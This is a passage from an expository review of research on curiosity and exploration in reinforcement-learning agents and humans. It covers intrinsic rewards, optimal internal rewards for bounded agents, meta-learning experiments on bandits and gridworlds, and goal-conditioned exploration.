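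This tie arises because the criterion requires a good reproduction in every world, including those where the alarm rings extremely late, while information gain is an average. Under the probabilities above, after 20 opportunities without an alarm, an agent puts the chance of a later alarm at about one in a million. If it has reason to trust those probabilities, it has lost little except time. The error of ½ matters more to an agent that doesn't trust its probabilities or needs the answer early.

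Viteri and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears when there are finitely many worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. Total undiscounted information gain and total Brier reward then both rise with every strict improvement in exploration. For infinitely many worlds, they prove the result for information gain under further conditions that prevent problems like the ever-later alarm. These results assume agents that maximise their reward perfectly, which real learning algorithms may not do.

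Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that works for any set of worlds, by adding up a policy's errors in reproducing a long list of possible histories. No general algorithm can calculate it, but an agent can plan with a finite version in small cases. Across 22 sets of four or eight worlds, planning to reduce the average error gave better evidence than the Brier reward in 18, tied in two and did worse in two. They chose how to present this comparison after looking at the cases, and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins, so the comparison is weak evidence that the new score is better in practice.

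### Information the agent can use

Even a perfect explorer by this criterion may learn nothing useful. A parcel robot that is about to leave the building for good has no use for knowing whether the alarm will ring. In the example of phoning the woman who may be out, all six robots put the chance that she is in at 0.4, so a reliable answer gives each of them 0.97 bits of information. Its value to them ranged from 0 to 2.4, depending on how much each robot valued leaving the parcel at reception. An answer from a colleague who is right 60 per cent of the time still gives 0.03 bits, although it was worth nothing to the robot that valued reception at 5.

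*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) treats intrinsic rewards as signals of the value of what an agent has learned. It defines this value as the return the agent can now expect from its present position, minus the return it could have expected from the same position with its original beliefs. Finding that a section of a maze is empty can have positive value, because the agent then has a smaller area to search, while watching static has none. In this account, prediction error works as a drive in places where surprising things tend to be useful, and fails where they don't. A reward for predictable observations suits dangerous places, but in a safe place it can leave an agent staring at a blank wall.

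Designers can limit the harm without knowing the true value. Lidayan and colleagues choose a quantity φ that measures how much the agent has learned so far, and reward only changes in it:

F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

where hₜ is the agent's history up to time t and γ is the discount factor. They prove that if φ never falls and has an upper limit, the best policy with the bonus eventually does almost as well at the task as the best policy without it. The reason is that φ must sooner or later almost stop rising, and there is then hardly any bonus left to chase.

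In one test, an agent faced 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. A bonus based on the number of different levers tried led the agent to try more of them, and it still settled on the right one. A bonus for varied behaviour over the last ten pulls kept drawing it away from that lever after it had found it. In another test, a car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. When it was rewarded directly for being far from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal, because reaching the goal ended the episode and the bonus. When the bonus depended on the greatest distance so far, the car learned to reach the goal sooner than it did with no bonus.

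The same approach solves the noisy-TV problem. If φ is the best accuracy the agent's model has reached on a fixed set of test cases, watching static can't keep raising it. The designer still has to choose the test cases, and that choice affects what the agent explores. For example, a robot tested on its knowledge of cupboards will look in cupboards.

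## Why would a limited agent do better with a curiosity drive?

Schmidhuber's premise in his 2008 paper is that curiosity helps limited agents in so many environments that building it in saves them the computation of learning it from scratch. In theory, some very general learning algorithms would discover for themselves that curiosity is useful and exploit it wherever it helped. But the theory leaves out constant factors in the running time, which can be huge. An agent limited to 10 trillion operations per second might take far too long to make the discovery, especially if task rewards are rare. However, a curiosity drive can also leave an agent staring at static.

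Part of the case for giving a limited agent a curiosity drive has mathematical support. An ideal explorer would calculate the value of everything it might learn, which is intractable. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng showed in 2009 that a limited agent can instead plan with its current model of the world and add a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. It catches up with the ideal agent in polynomial time, which means the time it needs grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger. In *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), Sorg derives a similar guarantee for a bonus that is larger where the agent's beliefs are more uncertain.

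### The designer's reward and the agent's

These proofs concern agents that eventually learn what they need, but many real agents never will because they can't plan far enough ahead or remember enough. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) studied what reward a designer should give such agents.

In most work on reinforcement learning, a single reward both measures how well the agent is doing and guides what it does. Sorg and colleagues separate these roles. The designer judges the agent by the task reward, but the agent maximises an internal reward that the designer chooses. The best internal reward is the one that leads the agent to earn the most task reward. For example, someone who cares only about winning at chess might still reward a program for capturing the queen. The internal reward can be the task reward itself, so the best choice is never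 worse than using the task reward alone, and Sorg and colleagues wanted to know when it is better.

Their first experiment used a simulated bird in a grid of nine squares. The grid has three corridors, each with a dead end on the right, and a worm lies at one of the dead ends. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at one of the other two. The task reward is 1 for each worm. The bird can see where the worm is, but it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The internal reward was a weighted sum of the task reward and a recency bonus,

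1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The bonus is zero for an action the bird has just taken and 0.9 for one it last took ten steps ago.

Sorg and colleagues varied the planning depth from 0 to 9 and searched for the best weights at each depth. At depth 0, the bird moves at random whatever its reward is, so the bonus made no difference. From depth 8, the bird can plan a route to the worm from any square, and again the bonus could not improve on the task reward. At the depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal. At some of them, a bird with the bonus ate as many worms as a bird without it that planned at least two steps further ahead.

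The bird can always see the worm, but from too far away it cannot plan a route. Without the bonus, all its moves then look equally good and it picks one at random. The bonus makes it try each corridor in turn until the worm is within planning range. A rule that favours untried actions can therefore help an agent with limited computation even when it has nothing left to find out.

In the second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but could see the worm only when they were on the same square. It also couldn't remember which dead ends it had already checked.

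| Bird | Worms eaten per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Unbounded | 0.1153 | 8.7 |

The bird with only the task reward did far worse than one moving at random. It learned to associate food with the squares where it had once eaten, and got stuck. The best internal reward weighted the recency bonus almost seven times as heavily as eating. The bird with this reward had an equally bad model of where food appears, but the bonus kept it searching.

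The unbounded bird in the last row remembers where it has looked. It checks one of the other two dead ends, and half the time it has to go on to the third. It gets no bonus for searching, but it searches better than any of the other birds because worms are worth finding. This fits the behaviour claim. The gap between the first and third rows is evidence for the drive claim.

### Which limits call for curiosity?

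The same paper contains two experiments in which the best internal reward was largely the opposite of curiosity. In one, the middle of the grid is a dark room covering two squares that the bird can't tell apart. Guided by the task reward alone, the bird keeps entering the room because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side, but it keeps coming out on the side it entered. The best internal reward heavily penalized the bird for being in places that its model persistently got wrong, and gave it only a small bonus for seldom-tried actions. With this reward, the bird took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 for the task reward alone and 0.0903 for the best possible bird that avoids the room.

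This bird did better by avoiding the dark room, because its model could not represent what happened inside and more experience would not have improved the model. A reward for prediction error would have sent the bird into the room. The penalty used averaged errors, which stay close to zero where the world is merely random, so the bird did not avoid chance events in general.

These weights also worked in the other experiment, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm. The bird's model couldn't represent this either. With the weights from the dark room, the bird ate 0.0782 worms per step, close to the 0.0806 it ate with weights chosen for the fan environment. With the task reward alone, it ate 0.0335.

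In a fifth experiment, a two-jointed pendulum had to swing its tip above a line. The useful extra reward was for the height of the tip, which has nothing to do with curiosity. The argument from limits therefore supports giving an agent some extra reward, and the right one depends on what the agent can't do. A parcel robot may need a reward for looking elsewhere if it forgets where it has been, or for staying out of the basement if its sensor fails there.

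The case for a general curiosity drive is stronger for agents that can in principle learn their whole environment. In simulations by Gruaz and colleagues, rewarding information gain was, with few exceptions, the best way to discover every location and build an accurate model. Rewarding novelty was the best way to keep visiting all locations evenly, which matters if something valuable might appear later. Combining the two was close to the best on all three measures in every class of environment, and agents that did so also collected task rewards very well.

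### What happens as the limits are lifted?

Sorg and colleagues conjectured that a designed reward, separate from the task reward, would not help an unbounded agent, and Sorg argued for this in the 2011 thesis. An unbounded agent given the task reward already earns as much of it as any agent could, so no other reward can make it do better. A separate reward has less room to help as agents become more powerful.

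This suggests that more capable AI systems will need a curiosity drive less, but the decline needn't be steady. In the first experiment, the benefit was zero for the random bird, rose as the bird began to plan, and fell to zero again only when it could plan all the way to its goal. Eight steps were enough to reach the goal because the world had nine squares. Sorg points out that the real world is too large to model or learn exactly, so an agent may become far more capable and still be far from the point where a drive stops helping. That point also depends on the task. A robot may need no curiosity to deliver parcels in a familiar building but benefit from it in a new one.

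The comparison so far leaves out the computation needed to find a good internal reward. Sorg and colleagues found theirs by repeatedly simulating the bird with different weights, and they didn't count that computation against the bird. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) counted it in *Strong Mitigation*. In their design, one part of the program adjusts the internal reward while another plans how to earn it, and both share the same computing time. They compared this program with one that used all its time to plan for the task reward.

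On a grid of fifteen squares, the program that adjusted its own reward did better than an ordinary planner when they had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the ordinary planner did better, and it acted optimally when it planned 11 steps ahead. In a larger grid with a different planning method, the threshold was about 8 milliseconds. When the agents in that grid also had to learn how the world worked, the program that adjusted its reward did better at every setting tested, partly because its reward made it explore persistently and so improved its model sooner. Both programs took a random action on a tenth of their steps, so the adjusted reward provided a benefit beyond that of random exploration.

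Bratman and colleagues also tested the board game Othello, where the program learned how much to reward itself for holding each square. With the same planning settings, it took up to about twice as long per move as the ordinary planner, but it won more games when both had equal time. As with the pendulum, the learned reward helped but was not a form of curiosity.

In the grids, Bratman and colleagues supplied the possible drives, including the recency bonus and a bonus for rarely tried actions, so the program had to learn only how much weight to give each one. Inventing the idea of a recency bonus would have taken much longer. The programs worked out a useful drive with very little computing time, which seems to count against Schmidhuber's premise, but the experiments fit a weaker version of it, in which the designer builds in the possible drives and the agent sets their strength.

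### A drive that evolution built in

Natural selection can take the place of the designer. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, treats reproductive success as the designer's reward and whatever an animal is born finding rewarding as the agent's reward. Selection favours a reward for exploring if animals that have it leave more offspring.

Singh and colleagues describe behaviour that fits this account. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and they will cross an electrified grid to do so. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to like it, which counts against an older theory that animals learn to like exploring because it has led to food. Exploring also keeps its appeal, while a learned reward wears off unless it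 keeps leading to food or something else the animal needs.

Singh and colleagues tested whether selection could produce such a reward by placing simulated agents in a grid with two boxes. To eat, an agent must find a closed box, open it and eat the food at once, before it escapes. In one version, the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Fitness is the amount of food eaten, so nothing an agent does in the first half adds to its fitness directly. They searched 54,000 reward functions for the one that led agents to eat the most over a lifetime.

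The best reward function rewarded eating and penalized hunger less when the agent opened a box than in most other situations. Agents with this reward function played with the empty boxes throughout the first half of their lives. By the time the food appeared, they had learned the way to both boxes and how to open them, and they ate more than agents rewarded only for eating. Some other reward functions made agents open the boxes even more often, but those agents did not take enough time to eat.

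The experiment shows that selection can favour play, but not that animal curiosity arose this way. The possible rewards depended only on hunger and the state of the boxes, so the search could produce a liking for opening boxes but not a general liking for learning. Singh and colleagues consider the difference between the two kinds of reward a matter of degree, because eating and playing with boxes are both only predictors of offspring, and playing is the more distant one. They cite an analysis by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who found that an animal that fully understood the world would do best with the single goal of leaving as many descendants as possible. Rewards for intermediate steps have evolutionary value only because animals lack that understanding. This is the biological counterpart of Sorg's argument about unbounded agents.

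The box example is also relevant to how long a drive should last. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that intrinsic rewards change the problem an agent is solving, so they should fade to zero once the agent understands how its surroundings work. Fading suits a robot in a building that never changes. But a bonus for opening boxes would be useless if it faded before the food appeared, and the bird that couldn't see the worm needed its recency bonus all its life. A lasting drive can also keep operating after it stops being useful, so the conditions that favour lasting drives are the most likely to produce something that looks like terminal curiosity.

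### Does human curiosity follow usefulness?

If human curiosity is a shortcut to useful knowledge, it should be strongest where learning would be most useful. Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, work out where that is. Suppose a person will need to respond correctly to various things in the future. Let p be the probability that a particular thing comes up, and c the person's confidence of responding correctly. The value of the person's knowledge is the sum over all things,

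V = Σ p × c

Confidence rises with the number of past encounters, h, but more and more slowly: c = 1 − e^(−γh), where γ is how easy the thing is to learn. One more encounter therefore raises the value of the person's knowledge at the rate

dV/dh = p γ e^(−γh)

Dubey and Griffiths propose that the feeling of curiosity approximates this rate. If everything is equally likely to come up, the rate is highest for things the person has never met, so they should be most curious about those. But if familiar things are more likely to come up, so that p is proportional to h, the rate is highest at h = 1/γ, where confidence is about 63 per cent, and the person should be most curious about things they partly know. For example, someone living in San Francisco has little reason to wonder about the weather in Kakamega, a town in Kenya, until they take a job there.

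Psychologists had treated novelty and moderate difficulty as rival explanations of curiosity. Dubey and Griffiths tested whether changing p, the probability of needing an item later, would shift people's curiosity from one to the other. *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information* reports the experiment, in which participants read 40 trivia questions and rated their curiosity and confidence. They could then wait ten seconds to see an answer or move on, and at the end they had to answer ten of the questions. As predicted, curiosity was highest at moderate confidence when a question's chance of being chosen for the final ten depended on confidence, and at the lowest confidence when every question was equally likely to be chosen.

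The result supports the idea that human curiosity responds to usefulness. It doesn't show that a drive is responsible, since wanting an answer because it may be on the test is ordinary planning. Dubey and Griffiths count any information-seeking as curiosity, whatever the motive, so their theory is not meant to distinguish a drive from planning.

A better test for a drive is what people do when learning earns them nothing. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) paid online participants one dollar regardless of how well they did. In each of 250 rounds, they chose one of four families of cartoon monsters and guessed which of two foods a member of that family liked. Three families' preferences followed rules, each harder than the last, and the fourth family's were random. Ten and colleagues told one group to learn as much as possible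 for a test at the end, and the other to choose whatever they wished. They analysed data from 382 people.

Nearly two thirds of the group with no learning goal still mastered at least two of the three learnable families. The group preparing for a test learned slightly more on average, but it spent 37 per cent of its rounds on the random family, compared with 23 per cent in the other group. Being told to learn made people more willing to persist with families they kept getting wrong, including the random one, which nobody could learn.

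Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices using their recent success rate with each family and their recent learning progress, meaning the change in that rate. A model with both factors fitted better than a model with either one alone for more than 70 per cent of people in each group. The average weight on progress was about the same whether or not people had a test to prepare for. Of the people whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly sought out families they were getting wrong. This difference does not show that following progress helped people learn, because people who learn quickly also have more progress to follow.

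In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people stayed longer with a subject when they were making more progress. They chose the next subject partly by how much progress they expected to make and partly by how new it looked.

Learning progress makes sense as a drive for a limited learner because it can be estimated by comparing recent results with slightly older ones, which takes almost no computation. The best way to divide study time depends on the exact shape of each learning curve, which the learner doesn't know in advance. *The Curious U* notes that following learning progress is optimal under certain assumptions, although researchers first adopted this rule for practical reasons. It is less clear which version people use. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress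 needs absolute values*, prefer a formula based on the size of the change in either direction, so that getting worse at something also attracts attention. They call for new experiments to tell the versions apart.

### Games and robots

Video games have been the main testing ground for curiosity drives in machines. The hardest of the standard games is *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring. An agent that explores at random almost never scores, so it gets no task reward to learn from. Schmidhuber had this situation in mind. Random network distillation, a curiosity method from 2018, became a standard point of comparison.

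In this game, the choice of drive can matter as much as having one. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, agents with most intrinsic rewards still fail to score at all. The paper's own method, which rewards learning progress, began scoring within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. Never Give Up (2020) had scored nothing after 50 million steps, although the version tested was a reconstruction because no official code exists.

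In many simpler Atari games, curiosity can replace the task reward. One likely reason is that designers build such games to reward exploration. A player has to survive to see anything beyond the opening scenes, so seeking novelty leads to progress. Few offices or laboratories are designed this way, and curiosity isn't enough for every game either. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) reports that curiosity alone can't complete the more complex Game Boy games.

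Research on simulated robots has continued to improve curiosity drives. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a network to judge which situations tend to follow which actions. The agent earns a reward for actions whose consequences the network can't easily distinguish from the agent's other experiences. Random static doesn't help the network make these judgements, so it doesn't affect the reward, and adding a noisy television did not change the agent's performance. With no task reward, the agent explored more of its surroundings than agents using earlier methods. The tests included mazes with a simulated ant and a simulated humanoid, tasks with a robot arm, and the survival game Craftax-Classic.

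That comparison measured success by how many different situations the agent reached. A curiosity drive should produce wide exploration, but an agent can cover a whole maze without getting better at anything its designer wants. The comparison shows which drive explores best, but not how much task reward a robot would gain from having one.

*GameBoyWorlds* uses curiosity more modestly, to find interesting stretches of play. Researchers repeatedly run an agent that earns a reward for reaching screens that look unlike any it has stored. These runs regularly turned up uses of a game's special mechanics, including some moves that a separate agent, built on a model trained on images, language and actions, did not know about or could not perform consistently.

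## Do agents learn to explore when rewarded only for the task?

The simulated birds in the last section searched well because Sorg and colleagues gave them a bonus for it. A more direct test of whether agents seek information as a means to an end is to reward them only for the task and see whether they still explore. Most such experiments use meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one from experience.

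### Learning how to learn

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, gave a neural network a long series of randomly generated tasks and let it attempt each one several times in a row. The network's memory carried over between attempts at the same task but not to the next task. Training slowly adjusted the network's connections to increase its total reward over all attempts at a task, so an attempt that earned little could be worthwhile if it improved later ones. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as an implicit need to explore each new task as fast as possible. In one of the tasks, the network had to find a target in an unfamiliar maze, and the best strategy was to search efficiently on the first attempt and go straight to the target on later ones.

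Duan and colleagues tested their agent on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown success rates. They compared it with standard methods, including Thompson sampling, the Gittins index and a greedy player. The Gittins index gives the optimal choice for an agent that discounts the future and plays forever. The greedy player always picks the machine with the highest estimated success rate.

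| Machines | Pulls | Random | Greedy | Thompson | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The trained agent scored nearly as well as the Gittins index player except in the hardest case. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy the Gittins player, it matched that player's score, so the network was capable of the better strategy but had not found it by trial and error. The greedy player also did very well over 10 pulls, so a high score in a short game is weak evidence that an agent explores.

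An agent can learn to explore without an exploration bonus if it is scored on the best of several attempts. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, point out that a greedy policy is optimal for an agent that never gets another try. Suppose one of two machines pays 1 and the other pays 0, and the agent thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the left one pays. If it is scored on a single pull, it should always choose the left machine, for an average of 0.75. If it is scored on the better of two independent pulls, it should choose the left machine only 75 per cent of the time, which raises the average to 0.81. Agents that Nishimori and colleagues trained this way on simple video games explored without a bonus. But the designer has changed the objective, since an agent scored on its best try is no longer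 maximising its average reward.

### The conditions for curiosity

In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, the long comment under Soares's post, Gwern Branwen treats curiosity as an ability like any other, which an agent will learn if it increases reward and not otherwise. Gwern predicts that curiosity will emerge only if the agent has memory, a long enough life, a way to turn knowledge into reward, and novelty that is partly learnable. An agent trained on enough varied simulations may look curious, but it would not value information for its own sake and would ignore it whenever it didn't increase reward.

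Agents that share what they learn can meet the conditions as a group. In the earlier break-even example, a trial lost 0.1 and gained 0.08 for each later use, so a robot that will make the choice only once has no reason to experiment. But if 100 such robots share what they learn, a single trial gains the fleet nearly 8, and the other 99 don't need to experiment. Robots can also copy skills, so a robot cat wouldn't have to practise pouncing as a kitten does. This is why Gwern thinks agents in a fleet may need little curiosity.

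Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, tested the conditions on novelty and lifespan. Their agent chose between two machines for T pulls. The safe machine always paid 0. The risky one paid μ on average, and for each new task the experimenters drew μ from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σ. The best plan is to pull the risky machine n times and then settle on whichever machine looks better. The best n is the one that maximises

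−n + (T − n) × E[μ if the agent's estimate of μ is positive, otherwise 0]

If the payouts have no random noise, one pull of the risky machine reveals μ. With σ = 1, that pull loses 1 on average and gains 0.083 for each later pull, so it is worth making if at least 12 pulls remain. With σ = 0.5, a good risky machine is so rare that about 236 pulls must remain. An agent with 100 pulls should therefore explore in the first case and never pull the risky machine in the second. Noise makes exploration less worthwhile, because the agent needs more pulls to learn the same thing.

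Lange and Sprekeler trained 400 RL² networks on different combinations of variety, noise, and lifetime length, and counted how often each network tried the risky machine. The networks explored in roughly the conditions where the theory predicted they would, and otherwise chose the safe machine every time. With longer lifetimes, they explored in a wider range of conditions, also as predicted. Because the experiment counted exploratory choices directly, it is better evidence of exploration than a high score.

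The results support Gwern's conditions. They also show that an agent does best with a hard-coded habit both when the habit is nearly always right and when a better alternative exists but would take too long to find.

### Removing the conditions one at a time

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) proposed three conditions for exploration to emerge from task reward alone. Tasks must repeat, the agent must remember earlier attempts, and training must credit actions for rewards that come much later. They then weakened each condition in turn.

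The agent was Llama 3.2, a language model with three billion parameters, retrained to estimate the value of each available action. It read a record of its recent actions, observations and rewards. The record was divided into small units called tokens, and its length determined how much the agent could remember. At every step the agent took the action with the highest estimated value. It had no exploration bonus and made no deliberately random moves.

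One test was a bandit problem with three machines. The other was Frozen Lake, a small gridworld in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal in t steps earned 1/t. After each attempt, the task changed with probability 1/n, so each task lasted n attempts on average. The scores below run from 0 for random play to 1 for an oracle that already knows the best actions. The first table also includes ε-greedy and Thompson sampling for comparison.

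| Mean attempts per task | ε-greedy, bandit | Thompson, bandit | Trained agent, bandit | Trained agent, gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

With tasks lasting 30 attempts on average, they also varied the agent's memory.

| Memory in tokens | Bandit | Gridworld |
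|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 256 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 32 | −0.05 | not tested |

The gridworld needed more memory because each attempt takes many steps and fills more of the record. In the bandit problem, the agent scored no worse with 256 tokens of memory than with 1,024.

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration vanishes without repeated tasks or memory, but they judged exploration mainly by reward. If every attempt brings a new task, an agent can't use what it has just learned, so exploring doesn't increase its reward. The ε-greedy and Thompson players also scored about 0 when tasks never repeated, even though they explore by design. The drop from 0.70 to 0.04 therefore shows that exploration stopped increasing reward, not that the agent stopped exploring. The same is true of the drop to −0.05 with 32 tokens of memory, since an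 agent that forgets its discoveries can't use them to get more reward.

Rentschler and Roberts also provide more direct evidence by recording where the agent went in one gridworld over ten trials. In the first three attempts, it spent 85 per cent of its time on the starting square and the square below, and never reached the goal. By the later attempts, it had found a route and almost never fell into a hole. In some trials, agents never found the goal, and in others they found it early by luck and stopped exploring. The worst failures came from repeatedly walking into walls. So the agent did discover things and use them, but it explored inefficiently.

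The second limitation is that random exploration was built into the training. All the training data came from agents choosing actions at random, so the model never had to discover which experiences were worth having. Before each test, the researchers also filled its memory with a record of random play. Lange and Sprekeler's networks earned a bonus for varied choices during training, which the researchers gradually removed, and this was important for training them. These experiments show that task reward can turn random behaviour into useful exploration, but not that it can produce exploration without some initial randomness. That was the concern of the commenter who asked under Soares's post how a mind gets there.

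### Exploration without credit for later rewards

Rentschler and Roberts tested their third condition by setting the discount factor between attempts to zero, so that actions earned no credit during training for helping later attempts. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.41 in the gridworld but hardly changed in the bandit problem, even though the agent no longer had any incentive to gather information for later.

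Rentschler and Roberts explain this by an effect they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. A player using Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout for each machine from its beliefs and picks the machine with the highest draw, so it sometimes tries a machine it is unsure about. Neural networks normally estimate only the average payout. But Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the estimates of a transformer, the type of network used in language models, vary so irregularly with the details of a long record that they behave like random draws. As evidence, they ran the agent many times on the same machines with different random records in its memory. Its early choices varied between runs and became more consistent as it gained experience. They think the effect is weaker in the gridworld because rewards several steps away are harder to estimate.

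A simpler explanation may be that greedy play gathers information in a bandit problem as a side effect. With the discount factor at zero, an agent that learned perfectly would be the greedy player. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the greedy player estimates an untried machine's rate at a half. When the first pull on a machine fails, its estimate for that machine falls to a third, so it moves on to an untried one. In Duan and colleagues' game with five machines and 100 pulls, the greedy player got about three quarters of the way from random play to a perfect score. Its early choices would also vary between runs, because different random records would make different machines look best. Rentschler and Roberts didn't include a greedy player in their comparison, so their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

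Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, show why scores alone can't settle this. They studied transformers that had learned bandit problems from recorded play, mostly by predicting the best action. In theory, such a network performs Thompson sampling if it has enough capacity and unlimited training data. Its choices should then depend only on how often it has pulled each machine and each machine's total payout, not on the order of the results. Chen and colleagues rearranged the records without changing those totals, and the networks' choices changed systematically. One network closely matched Thompson sampling on reward but still failed this test. The networks may still be good approximations, because a test with 5,000 records can detect even small deviations. Their training also differed from that of Rentschler and Roberts's agent,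 which nobody has tested this way.

### Paying for information

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that task reward can teach an agent to seek information as a means to an end. The agent had to identify a hidden target. It could answer at once or first consult tools, each with a known reliability, but every consultation reduced the reward for a correct answer. The problems were small enough for the researchers to calculate the optimal plan and compare the agent's choices with it.

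Suppose a parcel is equally likely to belong in either of two rooms. Each consultation gives the right room 80 per cent of the time and reduces the final reward by 2 per cent, and the robot can consult at most three times. After one consultation, the robot is 80 per cent sure. A second would either confirm the first result or leave the robot undecided between the rooms, so by itself it can't improve the robot's answer. A robot that looks only one step ahead therefore stops and earns 0.78 on average. The optimal plan earns about 0.86 by consulting a second time, and a third time if the first two results disagree.

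Wu and colleagues rewarded one group of transformers only for the final outcome, and another after each consultation for immediate progress towards a confident answer. The second reward is similar to the intrinsic rewards in earlier sections. The first group made choices closest to the optimal plan, while the second behaved most like the robot that looks one step ahead. In this case, agents learned to gather information better from the task reward than from a reward for the information itself.

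The researchers then gave each consultation increasing credit for the progress that came after it. The agents' choices shifted towards the optimal plan, and agreed with it more than with the one-step rule once later progress counted for somewhere between 50 and 70 per cent as much as immediate progress. So long-term credit does matter when information has a price and its benefit takes several steps to appear. The same difference between outcome and progress rewards appeared in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that read descriptions of the tools in ordinary English, including wording it had not seen in training. But the descriptions gave the tools' reliabilities as numbers, so the model didn't have to find out which tools to trust.

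### Exploring with only a goal

Some agents explore without receiving any reward from the environment. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an agent that knows only what state it should reach, such as a position in a maze. The algorithm represents each state s as a vector ψ(s), a list of numbers with a fixed overall length. It trains these vectors so that the agent can tell which states are likely to follow a given action. The agent then prefers actions that lead to states whose vectors resemble that of the goal g. Bastankhah and colleagues prove, under an assumption about how the vectors align, that this is the same as maximising an internal reward of

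ψ(s) · ψ(g)

at each state the agent visits, with later states discounted.

At first, all the vectors are nearly the same, so every state looks like the goal. When the agent visits an area and doesn't find the goal, training makes the vectors there more distinct. The component they all share with the goal doesn't help distinguish them, so it shrinks, and the area looks less like the goal. The agent then moves on to places that still resemble the goal. Once it reaches the goal, the vectors along its route become more similar to the goal's, and it starts to follow that route reliably.

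Bastankhah and colleagues tested this account by changing the vectors by hand. When they gave a patch of one room the same vector as the goal, the agent was strongly drawn to it and often detoured there on its way to the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite vector, the agent avoided it. A version that stored the vectors in a table also explored well, so exploration didn't depend on neural networks. But when they replaced the vectors with a separate similarity score for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. The compact vectors seem to be essential because they force states to share a limited space.

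This agent visits unfamiliar places because they might be the goal. That is closer to optimism, as the agent neither calculates what information is worth nor has an added curiosity drive. In a simulation with no goal, it kept moving to unvisited areas until it had covered all four rooms. In ordinary use, it switches from exploring to exploiting once it finds the goal, without the designer having to reduce an exploration bonus.

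*Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) followed up by testing this method on simulated tasks such as stacking cubes. The basic method worked on short tasks but did worse as the towers grew. When the researchers added a planner that chose a suitable number of intermediate goals, the agent learned to stack up to eight cubes without rewards or demonstrations. Two standard curiosity methods, including random network distillation, never completed the eight-cube tower in a billion steps. The agent with the planner also did best in two large mazes, where it had a single distant goal throughout training. These results suggest that for tasks with a well-defined end state, a goal can guide exploration better than a general curiosity drive. However, all the tests were in simulation, and many tasks can't be described by a single state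 to reach.

### Which limits produce exploration?

Not knowing which task they face gives these agents a reason to explore. Lange and Sprekeler's networks stopped exploring when the tasks were nearly all alike, because a fixed choice was then good enough. Most other limits, such as a short memory, a short lifespan, noisy evidence and training that ignores later rewards, discourage exploration because they make discoveries less useful. How much memory an agent needs depends on the task. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, 256 tokens were plenty for the bandit problem but far too few for the gridworld.

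Sorg and colleagues' forgetful bird seems to contradict this, since it gained a great deal from searching even though it couldn't remember where it had looked. But its bonus depended on how long ago it had last taken each action, which supplied a record of past behaviour. The bird was also looking for a worm it could eat at once, rather than information to use later. An agent with a poor memory can't benefit from learning for the future, but it may still do better by moving on than by staying where it is.

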